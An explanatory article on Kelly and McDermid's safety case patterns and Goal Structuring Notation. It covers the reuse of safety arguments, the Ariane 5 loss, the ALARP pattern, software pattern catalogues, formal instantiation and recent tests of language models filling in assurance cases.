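# Kelly and McDermid's safety case patterns and the reuse of safety arguments

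## Safety cases and the problem of copied arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a stated context. Companies that build or run nuclear reactors, railways and military aircraft write safety cases, usually because a regulator or a customer requires them. A safety case pattern is a reusable piece of such an argument. It keeps the reasoning, replaces the details of the particular system with blanks, and includes a written description of when the reasoning applies. Kelly and McDermid proposed the idea in *Safety Case Construction and Reuse Using Patterns* (1997). John McDermid was professor of software engineering at the University of York, and Tim Kelly had arrived there as a research student in 1994.

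### Who has to be convinced

Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, explained the definition almost word by word. It includes "acceptably" because nobody can achieve absolute safety, so the writer has to measure the system against some notion of tolerable risk. Kelly justified "context" by pointing out that nearly anything is dangerous in the wrong use, and invited readers to try arguing that a house-brick is safe.

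The main reader of a safety case is the regulator. Under older rules, the regulator prescribed how to build the system and the operator showed that it had complied. Newer rules require designers and operators to argue that the system is safe. Kelly traced the change to accidents such as the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster and the Clapham rail crash. Safety standards had existed in both cases, but the designers and operators had never shown that they had thought about safety systematically. In *Safety Case Development* (1995), Wilson, Kelly and McDermid also counted developers, independent assessors, customers, operators and possible victims among those with a stake in the safety case, and noted that they want different things from it. A customer will trade safety against cost and function, while a regulator cares mainly about safety.

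Kelly reviewed a number of safety cases and found that they commonly contained hundreds of pages of analysis but little explanation of how it bore on the safety objectives, so readers had to guess at the argument. Wilson and colleagues reported the same experience with industrial safety cases, which they always had to annotate and cross-reference before they could see the structure. The argument they found was often convincing, and they did not think that most safety cases were unsound. They thought the harm was mainly in cost and in the mistakes that people might introduce later, when they changed a document whose reasoning they could not see.

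### Drawing the argument

Researchers at York responded with the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing a safety argument as a diagram. In *Safety Case Patterns* (1998), Kelly and McDermid introduced the notation using a much simplified control system as an example.

The top claim, or goal, is that the control system is safe. It rests on two further goals. One is that the developers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated every identified hazard. The other is that they developed the software to an integrity level appropriate to those hazards, an integrity level being a grade of rigour in development. The hazard goal then splits into three:

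- hazard H1 no longer exists;
- the probability of H2 is below one in a million per year;
- the probability of H3 is below one in a thousand per year.

The software goal splits by component, with the primary protection system at integrity level 4 and the secondary one at the less demanding level 2. The solutions, GSN's term for items of evidence, are at the bottom. The evidence for the hazards consists of formal verification (mathematical proof about the software) and fault tree analysis, which traces a dangerous event back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The evidence for the integrity levels consists of records of the development process.

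Other elements, placed beside the goals, clarify what the goals mean. Context elements refer to the hazard analysis that produced the list of hazards, the document that sets tolerable rates, and the guidelines for each integrity level. A justification explains that the target for H2 is one in a million per year because that is the limit for catastrophic hazards. GSN also has a strategy element, which states how a goal breaks down into smaller ones, for example "argument by elimination of all hazards", but the control-system diagram doesn't include one.

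The elements at the side matter most to anyone who wants to reuse the argument. A rate of one in a thousand per year is good enough for H3 only because the tolerability document allows that rate for a hazard of H3's severity. If an engineer copied the goal and its fault tree into the safety case of another system, where the same failure would kill people, the argument would be wrong even if the fault tree were still correct.

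The notation came out of two York projects on a "safety argument manager", ASAM and ASAM-II, whose industrial partners included Rolls-Royce, British Aerospace and Lloyd's Register. According to the University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, a submission to Britain's national assessment of research, the first project tried to apply the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument directly. Toulmin had analysed how people support a claim with facts and a general rule that justifies the step from the facts to the claim. Industrial users also wanted to present their reasoning at several levels of detail, so the York group combined Toulmin's ideas with goal-based requirements engineering, a branch of software engineering that breaks a system's aims down into smaller ones.

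Wilson and colleagues' 1995 version of the notation already had goals, strategies, justifications and solutions. It also had some elements missing from the 1998 summary, such as "models" of the system to which a goal refers. They tried it on an experimental computer-aided braking system for cars, in an example of more than 50 pages. York admitted that early industrial users applied the notation inconsistently. A settled method came only with Kelly's doctoral work at the end of the decade.

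### What goes wrong with cut and paste

Wilson and colleagues noticed that a company which builds several similar systems repeats much of the material across their safety cases and seldom handles the repetition systematically. They left reuse for future work. By 1998 Kelly and McDermid had described how engineers often cut text from the last project's safety case and pasted it into the next. They found six faults in this practice.

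Opportunities to reuse a safety argument are hard to spot, so engineers miss them. When engineers do reuse arguments, they do so ad hoc, and a project manager cannot plan around it. Sometimes they carry an argument into a system where the context differs and a critical assumption no longer holds. Nobody tracks where an argument has been reused, so if it proves faulty, nobody can find the copies. Different teams argue the same point in slightly different ways for no good reason, which undercuts the company's claim to a mature process. There is also no medium for recording what experienced people know about building a good argument.

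Kelly and McDermid gave no figures for any of this and based the list on their observation of industry. Smith and Harrison (2005), in *Measuring reuse in hazard analysis*, later provided stronger evidence of the copying itself. They examined an existing safety argument for verbatim repetition, then a second case in which the analysts had a software tool to help them adapt what they reused. There was less word-for-word copying with the tool, but many of the changes were trivial. They detected these using edit distance, a count of the changes needed to turn one text into another. Near-identical wording does not prove error, since two hazards may need the same treatment, but the trivial changes suggest that easier editing will not by itself make people rethink an argument.

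The third fault, a changed context, is the most dangerous, and the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996 is a well-documented example. The argument that failed was a justification for a piece of software, not a formal safety case, but the mechanism is the same. Lions (1996), who chaired the inquiry board, reported in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* that the rocket used practically the same inertial reference system, the unit that measures attitude and movement, as Ariane 4. Engineers had identified seven variables in its software that could cause an error if their values were too large to convert. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the load on the processor. They reasoned that these three values were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

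One of the three was the horizontal bias, a quantity related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. Ariane 5 builds up considerably more horizontal velocity early in its flight than Ariane 4. The value became too large for its 16-bit integer about 37 seconds after the start of the launch sequence, and the unit shut down. The back-up, which ran identical software, had stopped a moment earlier for the same reason. The flight computer then read diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket broke up.

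The calculation that failed had no use after lift-off. It kept running in flight because of an Ariane 4 requirement about interrupted countdowns, and the board presumed that the Ariane 5 team had kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked the unprotected variables against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The source code did not mention the reasoning for leaving the variables unprotected, and the volume of documentation hid it from outside reviewers, though no one intended this. The fifth item in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* is a review of all flight software to find implicit assumptions in the code and its justification documents.

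Nearly two decades later, Conmy and Bate, in *Assuring Safety for Component Based Software Engineering*, took the accident as proof that context is the hardest part of safe reuse. They attributed the oversight to a new processing platform and to interactions with the rest of the system. This differs slightly from the board's account, which emphasized the trajectory, but their general point still holds.

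### Carrying one safety case to a new setting

Eight months before the Ariane flight, Fenelon, Kelly and McDermid at York had presented a method for this kind of reuse. In *Safety Cases for Software Application Reuse*, they asked how much of a safety case still holds when the software is moved to a new application or changed slightly.

Their opening example is a reactor protection system that shuts the reactor down, or "trips" it, when the core reaches a set temperature. The operator wants to raise that temperature by one degree. Physicists must first confirm that the core can withstand it. The old software test results still count if the new program is identical to the old one bit for bit, apart from the one constant. But if the constant goes from 127 to 128, the compiler may replace an ordinary comparison with a faster bit-shift operation, because 128 is a power of two, and then rearrange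 other code around it. The old results would then apply to a different program, so the engineers would need additional tests and an argument that the old and new results together are enough. Fenelon and colleagues called this supplement the "delta" on the safety case.

The method sorts changes into benign ones, which leave the affected goals satisfied, and challenges, which require a response (a redesign, a new operating procedure, or just more evidence). The engineer follows each response through the goal structure until reaching goals that still hold, and nothing beyond those goals needs rework.

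Fenelon and colleagues tried this retrospectively on changes to the trip system at the Dungeness B nuclear power station. One change narrowed the spread of temperature readings the system would tolerate. They argued that it was benign because a narrower range can only cause more trips, the change touches only the trip algorithm, and the constant sits in separate memory, so the old tests remain valid. The general form of this argument is that the change is harmless in itself, its effects stay local, and the existing evidence still holds. They called such forms "template arguments" and expected many benign changes to fit this one. This template is close to a pattern, though it has no description of its limits.

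Raising the trip temperature was harder because nobody had operated the reactor between the old set point and the new one, so past experience could not settle the matter. The authors thought a period of closer monitoring was the most likely answer. They also acknowledged that they could not say when a change, or a run of changes, stops being small. They expected the method to break down when a change met an assumption that nobody had written down, like the one Ariane 5 met on its first flight. This might happen at the first change or not even after several hundred.

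### Why patterns

A delta keeps one safety case up to date through a change. Kelly and McDermid wanted to extract the reasoning from a safety case so that other engineers could use it on systems the original authors had never seen. To do this, they borrowed the idea of patterns, which software engineers had taken from architecture.

The architect Christopher Alexander tried to describe what makes some buildings and streets pleasant to live in. In one example, reprinted in Rowell's *Patterns for Courtyards*, he contrasts a courtyard that people use with a "dead" one. People want to sit outside in private, but they feel uncomfortable with walls on every side, rarely visit a place that is not on their way somewhere, and hesitate to step straight from indoors into the open. A view out, paths that cross the courtyard and a porch resolve these conflicts. Alexander's catalogue entry, *115 Courtyards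 Which Live*, also starts with the problem, followed by "Therefore" and an instruction to provide a view to a larger space and at least two or three doors. An architect who follows it still has to design the courtyard. Kelly and McDermid made the point with their own drawings of a dead courtyard and a living one with a fountain.

Programmers had adopted the idea for software design and, in Kelly and McDermid's view, added a discipline of documentation. In *Design Patterns* (1995), Erich Gamma and colleagues described each design under a fixed set of headings, thirteen in Kelly and McDermid's list. The headings include the pattern's intent, motivation, applicability, consequences and known uses. Applicability is the most relevant to failures like Ariane's, because under it the author must state what has to be true before anyone reuses the work.

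Kelly and McDermid gave three reasons why patterns suited them. They wanted to reuse elements of an argument and ways of structuring it, rather than whole safety cases. They preferred examples that engineers could adapt to their own situation over hard rules. They also needed to record the intent and context of each argument to prevent inappropriate reuse. The first two reasons fit the evidence about copying fairly well. Copying a complete safety case brings along all its old assumptions, stated or not, and a fixed rule gives engineers little reason to ask whether it was meant for a system like theirs. Recording intent and context helps only if somebody reads the record and checks the new system against it, and nobody made that check on Ariane 5.

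GSN could represent the argument for one control system, with hazards H1, H2 and H3 written into the boxes. A pattern has to cover systems whose hazards nobody has listed yet, so Kelly and McDermid also had to extend the notation before they could draw a pattern in it.

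## How a safety case pattern is drawn, documented and filled in

A GSN diagram meant to serve many systems has to leave open both its structure (how many claims there will be and which of them apply) and its wording (the names and figures inside each claim). Kelly and McDermid added symbols to GSN to show what is left open in each, and compared them with the way OMT, a diagram notation for object-oriented software, represents design patterns.

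Kelly and McDermid's smallest example, the functional breakdown pattern, uses most of the symbols. Its argument is that a system is safe if each of its safety-related functions is safe and the functions either do not interact or interact harmlessly. In an invented example, a goods hoist carries pallets between two floors of a warehouse, and its safety-related functions are lifting the platform, holding it still and locking the doors.

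### Leaving the structure open

The pattern uses a single goal, "{Function Y} is safe", to cover all the functions. A solid ball labelled n on the link to that goal indicates multiplicity, which means that the engineer repeats the goal n times. A context element gives n by referring to the system's list of safety-related functions, so for the hoist the engineer draws the goal three times. Kelly and McDermid suggested compiling the list through a functional hazard analysis, which examines the harm that could follow if each function went wrong.

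A hoist can be unsafe even if each of its three functions is safe. For example, a motor and a door lock that each work correctly can still trap somebody if the motor starts before the lock has closed. The pattern therefore has two alternative goals, that the functions are all independent or that any interactions between them are not hazardous. GSN marks a choice like this with a solid diamond, and a label such as "1 of 2" gives the number of alternatives the engineer must support. The hoist's motor must not run while a door is unlocked, so its functions interact by design and the engineer has to show that the interactions are not hazardous.

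A choice can also require more than one line of support. Origin Consulting's *GSN Community Standard Version 1* (2011) gives the example of a claim that needs at least two of five possible forms of argument.

A hollow ball marks an optional link, used for support that only some systems need. The functional breakdown pattern has no optional links, but an author could add an optional goal about remote control. The engineer would keep this goal for a hoist with a remote control and delete it otherwise.

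When a pattern combines multiplicity with choice, a ball above the diamond applies to all the alternatives, while a ball below it repeats only the branch it sits on. For example, if an engineer could support a claim with either one mathematical proof or several series of tests, the pattern's author would put the ball on the testing branch.

### Leaving the wording open

Curly braces mark a blank, as in "{System X} is safe". A small triangle under an element means "to be instantiated", so the engineer still has to fill in the blank. A hollow diamond means "to be developed", so the engineer still has to support the claim. An element can carry both marks, one laid over the other.

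The functional breakdown pattern shows why GSN needs the two marks. Once the engineer has replaced "{System X}" with "the goods hoist", the top goal needs nothing more, because the rest of the pattern supports it. The goal that all functions are independent has no blank, but the engineer still has to find an argument for it. For "{Function Y} is safe", the engineer has to fill in the blank, for example with "the door lock", and then show that the function is safe, which may take months of analysis.

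A blank can also leave the choice of evidence until later. In Origin Consulting's example, the pattern specifies only "quantitative evidence" for a claim about a failure rate. The engineer later chooses between a fault tree and a Markov model (a calculation of how a system moves between working and failed states).

All these marks belong to the pattern, and authors must remove them from the finished safety case. If a triangle or a pair of braces remains in a delivered argument, readers can easily see that the work is unfinished. Text pasted from an old safety case has no such marks, so it looks finished even before anyone has adapted it.

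### How the standard changed the symbols

The 2011 standard adopted the extensions in an annex. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British body for people who work in system safety, later took over the standard. Its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) moved the extensions into the main definition of the notation, keeping the shapes but changing some of their meanings.

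| Symbol | Version 1 (2011) | Version 3 (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Solid ball | Zero or more copies | One or more copies, unless the label allows zero |
| Hollow ball | Zero or one copy | Optional: the engineer may include the branch or leave it out |
| Solid diamond | Called "option" | Called "choice"; without a label, any number of alternatives from one to all |

Renaming the diamond cleared up a confusion between "choice" and "option" in earlier versions, according to SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021). The change to the solid ball matters more to someone reading an old pattern. Under the 2011 rules, a pattern with an unlabelled ball on a goal about tolerable hazards fits a system that has no such hazards. The same drawing requires at least one under the 2021 rules, so to allow for none the author has to write a range that starts at zero.

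The use of brackets is less settled. SCSC's *GSN Community Standard Version 2* (2018) put identifiers in curly brackets and used angle brackets for descriptive text that an author replaces entirely. Version 3 specifies curly brackets for blanks, but its worked example, about aircraft braking and fuel software, uses angle brackets.

### Why the diagram alone is not a pattern

In 1997, Kelly and McDermid paired the graphical notation for patterns with a "pattern language" for describing them and attached one fully documented example. In 1998, they insisted that a diagram without a description is not a safety case pattern. They expected "ignorant and inappropriate use" of an argument if its author did not record its purpose and where engineers should and should not use it.

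Kelly and McDermid printed the functional breakdown diagram without its documentation, and it shows the danger of using a pattern that way. Suppose the hoist has a sharp metal edge at hand height, which can injure someone even when the power is off and isn't part of any function. An engineer could fill in every blank and support every goal, and still have no argument about the edge. A note on applicability could state that the pattern covers only hazards that arise from functions, which the diagram doesn't show.

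Kelly and McDermid described patterns under the headings that Gamma and colleagues had used for software designs. They explicitly linked this documentation to only one of their six faults of copying, reusing an argument in the wrong context. The headings are also relevant to the other five, to varying degrees.

| Fault of copying | Headings that address it | What the author records |
|---|---|---|
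| Missed opportunities | Name, Also Known As, Intent, Related Patterns | What the argument achieves, under names that others might search for |
| Unplanned reuse | Consequences, Implementation | The work that remains, and the order in which to do it |
| Changed context | Applicability, Possible Pitfalls | The conditions and information that the argument needs, and known mistakes |
| No record of copies | Known Uses | Earlier safety cases that contain the argument |
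| Needless variation | Structure, Participants, Collaborations | One shared form, the role of each element, and how the elements work together |
| Lost knowledge | Motivation, Implementation, Examples | Why somebody created the pattern, and practical advice |

Applicability and Consequences are the most useful headings. Under Applicability, the author writes down assumptions that might otherwise go unstated, so that they can be checked. Under Consequences, the author lists the claims that will still need support after the pattern has been applied. A project manager can use that list to estimate the cost of the remaining work, and a reviewer can use it to check whether the engineers left the argument unfinished.

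Known Uses is the weakest remedy. It helps trace a faulty argument only if each team that uses the pattern reports back and somebody updates the entry, and nothing in a pattern enforces this.

Version 1 of the standard defined the symbols but did not list headings for documenting a pattern. For a decade, an author could therefore follow the standard and publish what Kelly and McDermid would have called an incomplete pattern. Version 3 introduced a "pattern definition" with twelve topics, close to the original list, and placed the pitfalls under Implementation. SCSC did not fix a format for the definition, and described examples and known uses only as potentially useful.

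### The ALARP pattern at work

The fully documented pattern in the 1998 paper concerns ALARP, the principle that a tolerable risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". Those responsible for a system must keep reducing such a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be disproportionate to the benefit. Kelly wrote the pattern in February 1997. He wanted a top-level argument for compliance with the principle and a more structured alternative to arguing about every hazard in the same way.

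The top goal is that the developers have addressed the system's hazards in accordance with ALARP. Three goals support it:

- no intolerable risks are present;
- all tolerable risks are as low as reasonably practicable;
- the risk from every remaining hazard is negligible.

The engineer begins with the context elements. One refers to the list of identified hazards and their risk levels. Three others define "intolerable", "tolerable" and "negligible". Kelly and McDermid offered a four-category scheme in which A is intolerable, B and C are tolerable, and D is negligible.

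Suppose the hoist has five hazards. A load falling on somebody underneath is in category A, the platform moving while somebody is loading it is in category B, and a door trapping a hand is in category C. A scratch from the pallet gate and a bruise from the folding handrail are both in category D.

The engineer can now set the multiplicity labels to one intolerable hazard, two tolerable and two negligible. For the falling load, the pattern lets the engineer claim either that the hazard no longer exists or that the developers have reduced its risk to a tolerable level. Cleaners sometimes have to work under the platform, so the developers cannot close off the space. They fit a second brake instead, which reduces the risk to category B.

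Once the risk is tolerable, the hazard joins the tolerable branch, where the engineer must still show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. Every hazard in that branch needs three claims, namely that the hazard is necessarily present because of some benefit, that the developers have taken measures to reduce the risk, and that reducing it further would require disproportionate expense. The table uses the original diagram's labels.

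| Hazard | Category at first | Claims still to support | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling load | A | Reduced to a tolerable level (G7); necessarily present (G10); measures taken (G11); further reduction disproportionate (G12) | 4 |
| Movement during loading | B | G10, G11, G12 | 3 |
| Trapped hand | C | G10, G11, G12 | 3 |
| Scratch from the gate | D | Shown to be negligible (G9) | 1 |
| Bruise from the handrail | D | G9 | 1 |
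| **Total** | | | **12** |

If the developers had eliminated the falling-load hazard, a single claim of elimination would have replaced its four claims, for a total of nine. The pattern gives the engineer the wording of these claims and a place for every hazard on the list. It also makes it hard to forget that a risk which has just become tolerable still needs an ALARP argument.

The engineer has to supply the evidence and the meaning of "disproportionate". Suppose a third brake would cost £40,000 and prevent harm that the company values at £5,000 over the life of the hoist. The cost is eight times the benefit. If the company defines "disproportionate" as more than three times the benefit, the engineer can claim that the company need not fit the brake. If the threshold is ten times, the claim is false and the company has to fit it. The diagram is the same in both cases. Kelly and McDermid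 warned that without an agreed stopping point, engineers would spend very different amounts of effort on risks of the same level.

Their other pitfalls concern the definitions. If the company defined only category B as tolerable, no branch would cover a category C hazard such as the trapped hand. The definitions also have to match the hazard list. A definition in accidents per year is hard to apply to a list that grades hazards as "serious" or "minor". The threshold for "disproportionate" has to agree with the definition of "negligible", since it makes no sense to require the company to reduce a risk below the level it would ignore.

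The printed instructions contain a serious error. According to the text, a reference to the hazard log is enough to support the claim that the system has no intolerable risks if no *tolerable* risks were ever present. The diagram correctly gives the condition as no *intolerable* risks ever being present. An engineer who followed the text for a system with one intolerable hazard and no tolerable ones could cite the log and leave out the most important part of the argument. Reuse would spread such a mistake to other safety cases. The Known Uses entry names only an argument for an industrial press, and the Examples entry is "TBD".

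The argument also has two gaps that an engineer would have to fill. First, it covers identified hazards, but no goal states that all hazards have been identified. Origin Consulting's later drawing of the control-system argument partly fills this gap with an explicit assumption that the developers have identified all hazards. Second, the pattern treats hazards one at a time, and no goal addresses their combined risk, which may be intolerable even if each individual risk is tolerable.

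### Other kinds of pattern

Kelly and McDermid found patterns at every level of a safety argument, from ways of dividing up the top claim to the inferences that an engineer can draw from one kind of evidence. Some patterns work in many industries, but others, such as an argument for compliance with a particular nuclear regulator's principles, are of little use outside one industry. Kelly developed a larger collection in his doctoral thesis, and SCSC's online catalogue now includes patterns from that early work.

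Top-down patterns start from a broad claim and divide it. The control system architecture breakdown divides the claim according to a generic model of a control system, so the engineer argues about each part of the model in turn. The hazard-directed integrity level argument supports the claim that a subsystem's developers worked to an integrity level appropriate to the hazards the subsystem contributes to. Records of a level 4 process cannot establish this without an argument that level 4 was the right level. Origin Consulting raised this problem with the control-system example, saying that a reviewer could reasonably ask for a justification of the levels given to its two protection systems.

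A bottom-up pattern starts from evidence the engineer already has. The fault tree evidence pattern, for example, sets out the kinds of claim that a fault tree can support. An engineer might use a fault tree to claim that no single failure can make a hoist drop its load. The pattern helps engineers avoid claiming more than the analysis established.

Diverse argument and safety margin are general patterns for constructing arguments, and an engineer can apply them to almost any claim. They use different methods to achieve the same aim, which SCSC lists as creating strong confidence in a goal, with an argument that can withstand change and criticism.

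A diverse argument supports one claim in separate ways. The hoist's engineer might back a claim about the brakes with both test results and a fault tree. If a reviewer finds a flaw in the tests, the fault tree still gives the claim some support. If each line of argument has a one in ten chance of being wrong and the two are independent, the chance that both are wrong is one in a hundred. But if the tests and the fault tree rely on the same mistaken model of the brakes, that chance may be close to one in ten, and the second argument adds very little. SCSC advises reviewers to look for this kind of shared flaw.

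A safety margin argument relies on evidence that exceeds the requirement. If the brakes may fail at most once in 1,000 years and the analysis predicts one failure in 5,000 years, the engineer could later double the estimated failure rate and still meet the target. If the analysis had predicted one failure in 1,100 years, doubling the rate would miss the target. In SCSC's view, however, a deliberately pessimistic analysis that only just meets a target may be more persuasive than an optimistic one that meets it easily. A margin also holds only for the conditions for which it was calculated, as the loss of Ariane 5 showed.

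## What case studies, formal analysis, experiments and surveys show

Kelly's early patterns each covered one part of an argument, and none dealt specifically with software. Researchers at York later designed sets of patterns that engineers could combine into a complete software safety argument, and they tried one set on real projects.

### A linked catalogue for software

R. A. Weaver produced the first linked set of software safety argument patterns in a 2003 York thesis. Hawkins and Kelly built on this work in *A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue* but found three weaknesses. Weaver's patterns concentrated on known ways the design could fail and gave too little attention to other aspects of software assurance. They dealt with the tracing of safety requirements at a single point, although engineers develop those requirements as the design becomes more detailed. They also left little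 room for the different arguments that a new technology might need.

Hawkins and Kelly's catalogue has five patterns. The top-level pattern divides the claim that the software is acceptably safe by hazard, and then by the ways the software could contribute to each hazard. In the goods hoist, for example, the software could contribute to a hazard by starting the motor too soon.

The next pattern follows each contribution down through the "tiers" of the design, which might be the architecture, the detailed design and the source code. At every tier the engineer has to support the same four claims:

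- the software meets its safety requirements;
- those requirements suit the design at this tier and trace back to the tier above;
- the developers have not introduced hazardous errors into the design at this tier;
- they have worked out what could go wrong at this tier and how to mitigate it.

The pattern does not fix the number of tiers, so it fits many development processes, but this generality weakens the documentation. According to the Applicability entry for the top pattern, engineers should use it whenever a safety case needs a software safety argument, which rules out almost nothing. The entry on pitfalls is more useful because it includes a warning that the whole-system analysis may have missed some of the ways software contributes to hazards.

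### Trying the patterns on two systems

In *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue* (2011), Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues reported two case studies. One concerned the Wildcat, an all-terrain vehicle that BAE Systems had adapted to drive itself along a route of GPS waypoints. When the Wildcat lost its GPS signal, it estimated its position from an inertial unit and other sensors. The error in this estimate could grow without limit, for example in a long tunnel, until the vehicle hit something its planned path avoided.

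The researchers had derived safety requirements for the vehicle before they used the patterns. One was that it had to avoid collisions while moving, and another was that it had to keep to its last good path until the GPS signal returned. Neither requirement mentioned software, and engineers could have met the second with hardware alone. The pattern has a blank for the software's contribution to the hazard, so the researchers had to state what that contribution was. They wrote that the software fails to plan a safe path when the GPS signal is lost or blocked, which gave them a starting point for the software argument. When they broke the requirement down, they specified that the software should halt the vehicle after 30 seconds without a signal, and noted that a vehicle halted in a tunnel might fall into enemy hands.

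These researchers had never used the patterns and had little experience of safety cases. Hawkins and colleagues concluded from the researchers' relative success that the patterns are fairly easy to understand. This is weak evidence about development teams in industry, because the researchers built only part of an argument, about one aspect of one hazard, and stopped where they would have needed evidence. The missing statement about software also confused them at first. Hawkins and colleagues asked for clearer guidance on instantiation, especially for large and complex safety cases.

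The other study concerned safety-critical avionics software at an early stage of development. One component, the Controller, performed the software's main functions. Another, the Safety Monitor, checked every critical output and blocked any that would violate the safety properties, which the engineers had written in the mathematical language Z. At each tier, the team had evidence or planned to gather it.

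| Tier | Evidence | What the engineers checked the software against |
|---|---|---|
| Whole software | System tests | The safety properties |
| Architecture | Module tests | The Safety Monitor's own specification |
| Class design | Unit tests | The design specification |
| Source code | Static analysis | Proof annotations in the code |

Only the system tests checked the safety properties directly. If a designer had misunderstood a property, the code could pass every unit test and still violate it. Hawkins and colleagues recommended restating the properties at each tier and showing that each restatement was faithful. They also found that the team had looked for new kinds of failure only at the architecture tier, and in a fairly unstructured way.

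Both studies show that engineers can find real gaps in an argument by working through a pattern, but not that this method reveals more gaps than others. Hawkins and colleagues thought the avionics team might otherwise have found the problems later and at greater cost, but they had no second team working without patterns for comparison. An experienced reviewer or a good checklist might have revealed the same gaps. The researchers were also judging patterns they had designed themselves.

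A decade later, two of them helped to set a stricter standard. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins distinguished case studies of a method in its natural industrial setting from those that only illustrate it. They wrote that illustrations help to explain a method but have no external validity, so they give no grounds for expecting the same result elsewhere. The Wildcat study is mostly an illustration by this standard. The avionics study is closer to an industrial test, since the development team commented on the results. The team said that many of the things it focused on were general assurance activities, with no direct bearing on how the software could contribute to a hazard.

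### Defining a pattern mathematically

Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai, at NASA's Ames Research Center, wanted software to fill in patterns automatically. Existing tools could copy a pattern's diagram, but engineers then had to replace the blanks by hand. In *A Formal Basis for Safety Case Patterns* (2013), they found that GSN did not define some of the exact rules such software needs.

They defined the meaning of a pattern P, written ⟦P⟧, as the set of all finished arguments that an engineer can reach from P by four kinds of step:

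- replace a blank with a value of the right type;
- resolve a choice by keeping between *l* and *h* of the alternatives, where *l* and *h* are the limits on the label;
- resolve a multiplicity by making between *l* and *h* copies;
- unroll a loop by adding another copy of the part that repeats.

Some drawings that GSN allowed make no sense under these rules. Suppose an author puts a multiplicity ball above the goal "The tests are adequate", and neither that goal nor anything below it contains a blank. Making three copies would produce three identical goals. Denney and Pai therefore required every repeated element with fixed wording to lead eventually to an element with a blank, with no other repeated fixed-wording element in between.

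The GSN standard did not cover loops, although some authors had drawn them. The tiered software pattern has one because an engineer can support a safety requirement by applying the pattern again at the next tier down. The engineer can leave the loop by providing evidence at the current tier. Without that option the argument would never end, and Denney and Pai ruled out loops with no exit. Unlike ordinary GSN, they also did not let one goal rest on another without a strategy between them. Kelly and McDermid's control-system argument would break this rule.

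Their algorithm fills in a pattern from a table. A much reduced table for the hoist might look like this:

| Where to attach the row | Requirement | Lower-level requirements | Check | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the argument | Doors stay locked while the platform moves | Lock closes before motor starts; motor stops if lock opens | | |
| "Lock closes before motor starts" | | | Timing test | Report 1 |
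| "Motor stops if lock opens" | | | Simulation | Report 2 |

The algorithm works through the table row by row. It creates an element for each value, adds any fixed wording that belongs above it, and attaches the result at the place named in the first column. The number of values must stay within the pattern's limits, and a row cannot skip a blank higher up its branch. Denney and Pai stated, without proof, that the output always belongs to ⟦P⟧ if the table and the pattern both satisfy the rules.

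It guarantees only the form of the argument. If Report 2 describes a different lock, the algorithm will still produce a well-formed argument with the wrong evidence. The algorithm also leaves out elements that have no value in the table, and this version of the mathematics excludes the triangle and hollow diamond marks. If the engineer forgot the third row, the goal about stopping the motor would appear with no support and no mark to show that it needed any. Denney and Pai said the marks would be straightforward to add.

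They expected automation to save effort because reviewers could examine one small pattern for fallacies instead of many large arguments, but they did not measure this. In 2015, Patrick Graydon surveyed twenty studies of formal assurance arguments and found that most of their authors also speculated about the benefits without providing concrete evidence.

### Filling in patterns with language models

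Denney and Pai's algorithm requires someone to compile the table first. In *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, Odu, Belle and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could produce assurance cases from a pattern and ordinary text. They rewrote published patterns as lists of logical statements and gave them to GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, two OpenAI models that newer ones have since surpassed. Each model ran five times on every combination of four systems and eight prompt versions, for a total of 320 assurance cases across both models.

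Odu and colleagues compared each generated case with a published, human-written case that used the same pattern. Their main measure, semantic similarity, is 1 when two texts are identical. The best median score was 0.23 without a pattern and 0.92 with one. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the pattern, because the prompts that scored 0.92 also included information about the system. GPT-4o's median scores with simpler prompts better separate the effect of the pattern from that of the system information.

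| System | No pattern | Pattern only | Pattern and system information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for drones | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Underwater vehicle | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Infusion pump | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Messaging server | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

For the drone system, the pattern alone accounted for nearly all of the similarity to the reference case. A reference case written from a pattern shares much of the pattern's wording, so a model can score well by repeating the pattern and inserting the system's name. For the infusion pump, most of the gain in similarity came from information about the pump.

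The multiplicity label in the underwater vehicle's pattern, which combined an ALARP argument with another pattern, was ambiguous because it called for "one or more" copies of a goal. The human-written case had 24 elements, including three copies of the goal, two of them undeveloped. Given the same prompt, GPT-4 Turbo produced 18 elements with one copy, which the label allowed, while GPT-4o produced 42 elements and developed all three copies. Odu and colleagues' text comparison counted GPT-4o's extra elements against it, even though a more fully developed argument might be better.

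Similarity to a reference is therefore a poor measure of quality, and it does not measure safety at all. The reference case for the infusion pump includes the goal that overinfusion (giving the patient too much of the drug) "is mitigated", but provides nothing to support it. A model that matched the reference perfectly would reproduce this gap. Two of the researchers rated the best set of outputs by hand from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable). GPT-4o's drone cases averaged 2 from both researchers, while its pump cases averaged 3.8 from one and 3.2 from the other.

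Later experiments with other models also had mixed results. *Explainable Compliance Detection with Multi-Hop Natural Language Inference on Assurance Case Structure* (2025) tested whether 13 models could write assurance cases in a set format. Phi-4 succeeded in 95 of 100 attempts and gemma-2-27b in 5. Some of the failed outputs contained no evidence, and others just repeated the template.

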